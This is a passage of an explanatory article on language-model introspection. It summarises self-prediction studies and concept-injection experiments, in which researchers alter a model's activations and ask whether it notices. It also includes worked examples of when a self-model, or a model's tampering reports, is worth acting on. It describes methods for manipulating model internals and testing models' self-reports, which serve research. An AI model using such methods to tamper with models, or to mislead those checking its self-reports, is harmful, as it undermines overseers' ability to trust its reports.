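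The results are worse for models without special training. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions with their behaviour in nine evaluations of tendencies such as giving in to pushback and misusing a tool. The correlation was only 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match. It rose to 0.24 when the models could see the exact test items. Asking instead about "capable AI agents in general" gave a correlation of 0.28, which accounts for only about 8% of the variation. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answers did, and the most advanced models showed no clear advantage in predicting themselves.

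A model can also answer questions about itself correctly without using internal information. Some models, for example, can write a sentence and then correctly report their *sampling temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks words. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested whether this was introspection by having models judge each other's temperature from the same sentences. Models judged their own temperature no better than that of other models. *In-Context Neurofeedback* explains that a model asked for a "crazy" sentence generally reports a high temperature, whatever the real setting is.

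Even a true advantage in self-prediction doesn't necessarily mean that a model has a self-model. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) note in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that Binder and colleagues' model might just be simulating its own computation. A calculator could likewise predict what it would display for 7 × 8 by multiplying 7 by 8. Its prediction would be correct even if a fault made it display 54, because the same fault would affect the prediction.

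A self-model can still be useful without privileged access. A mouse can use a record of its false alarms to decide when to run, even if a careful observer could learn just as much. Language models can learn about themselves this way too, though *Strangers to Themselves* found that training a model on its own record changed the behaviour it was learning to predict. The improvement in its predictions also didn't extend far beyond the behaviour in the record.

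### Language models that detect changes to themselves

Other experiments change a model's activations and ask whether it can tell. At the AI company Anthropic, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used a method called concept injection:

1. Record the model's activations when the prompt asks about a particular word, such as "dust", and subtract the average for other words. The difference represents the concept.
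2. Tell the model that a researcher may inject thoughts into its mind, and ask whether it detects one.
3. In some trials, add the pattern for the concept to the model's activations while it answers.
4. Count a success only if the model reports an injection before it mentions the concept, and then names the concept correctly.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models Lindsey tested, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Weak injections usually went undetected, and very strong ones made the model talk about the concept or produce garbled text. The results also depended on the question. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, an injection raised the rate of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised the concept.

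Lindsey writes that his definition of introspective awareness "is not binary", since a system might have it for only some of its states and in only some contexts. The later paper *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) distinguishes three abilities: detecting a change, finding which sentence it affected, and identifying its content. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that models can detect an injection without being able to identify its content.

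The results in *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) support this distinction. Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles both images and text, reported 61% of concept injections, compared with 9% of random injections. But it named the right concept in only 3.3% of trials, compared with 8.7% when the researchers injected the concept without asking about injected thoughts, so even its correct answers may not have come from recognising the injection. In another part of the study, a model named the concept in 31.3% of trials and gave three false alarms in 972.

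An injection might also make a model more likely to say yes. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) treats this as a serious problem for tests that ask only whether an injection happened. Lindsey checked for it by asking unrelated questions to which the model would normally answer no, and found no increase in yes answers. *Did I See It or Think It?* found no increase either, so this bias probably doesn't explain the results of either study, though it may explain others.

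Singh and colleagues have a stronger objection. In Lindsey's trials, an injection is the only unusual thing that can happen, so a model could succeed by detecting anything unusual. Singh's team added trials that left the activations alone but began with an instruction such as "You are obsessed with X". Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with few false alarms in normal trials, but they often reported an injection in the added trials. When the models could choose between a manipulated prompt, an injection and neither, they couldn't reliably tell manipulated prompts from injections.

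Singh and colleagues expect that training could teach models to tell the difference, and they don't conclude that models can't introspect. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* reports that a model trained to detect injections separated them from normal trials by 5.15 standard deviations. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, a cut-off halfway between them would give about one mistake in 200 trials.

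But Singh and colleagues argue that even perfect detection wouldn't settle whether the model represents its own states. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size. The report would be correct, but the rule wouldn't represent the model's thoughts as thoughts. They think researchers will have to look inside the model to tell such a rule from introspection in the strong sense. By the broader definition used here, the rule's output is a very limited self-model if the system uses it to choose its actions.

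### When a better self-model changes nothing

A self-model can improve gradually without changing the agent's decisions. The earlier agent that had to choose between planning and instinct gained nothing from its reliability model until the model was right more than 60% of the time, and body models can also have such thresholds.

Suppose a monkey comes to a gap with fruit on the other side. It can clear 80% of such gaps. The fruit is worth one meal, and a fall loses nine. If the monkey always jumped, it would lose one meal per gap on average, so without further information it should stay where it is. Now give it a body model that correctly judges whether it can clear a gap with probability *q*. If it jumps only when the model predicts success, its average gain is

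0.8*q* − 9 × 0.2(1 − *q*) = 2.6*q* − 1.8

meals. This is positive only if *q* is above about 0.69. As the model improves from 50% to 69% accuracy, the monkey should still never jump. At 80% it gains 0.28 meals per gap, and with a perfect model it gains 0.8.

How accurate the model must be to be useful depends on the decision. If the monkey would lose only six meals by falling, the model is useful above 60% accuracy, but if it would lose 36, the model has to be right more than 90% of the time. Above soft ground, where a fall would lose it one meal, the monkey should jump by default, and the model has to be right more than 80% of the time before the monkey should let it prevent a jump.

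The usefulness of a language model's reports about itself also depends on circumstances such as how often the reported event happens. Suppose a model correctly reports tampering in 31.3% of the runs where it happens and gives a false alarm in 0.3% of the others. About 92% of its reports of tampering are correct if someone tampers with one run in ten, but only about 9% are correct if someone tampers with one in a thousand. An operator who loses 1 by investigating a report and gains 5 by catching tampering needs more than 20% of reports to be correct, so the reports are worth investigating in the first case but not in the second.

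Thresholds also affect how self-models could evolve. If a monkey's body model were useful only for gaps where the monkey would lose nine meals by falling, selection wouldn't favour small improvements until the model was nearly 70% accurate. But a monkey also has to decide which branches to trust and which rivals to fight. If these decisions have different thresholds, each improvement can change a few more of them, and the benefit may grow fairly smoothly. A test based on a single decision, such as whether to scrape off a mark, can still show a sudden change.
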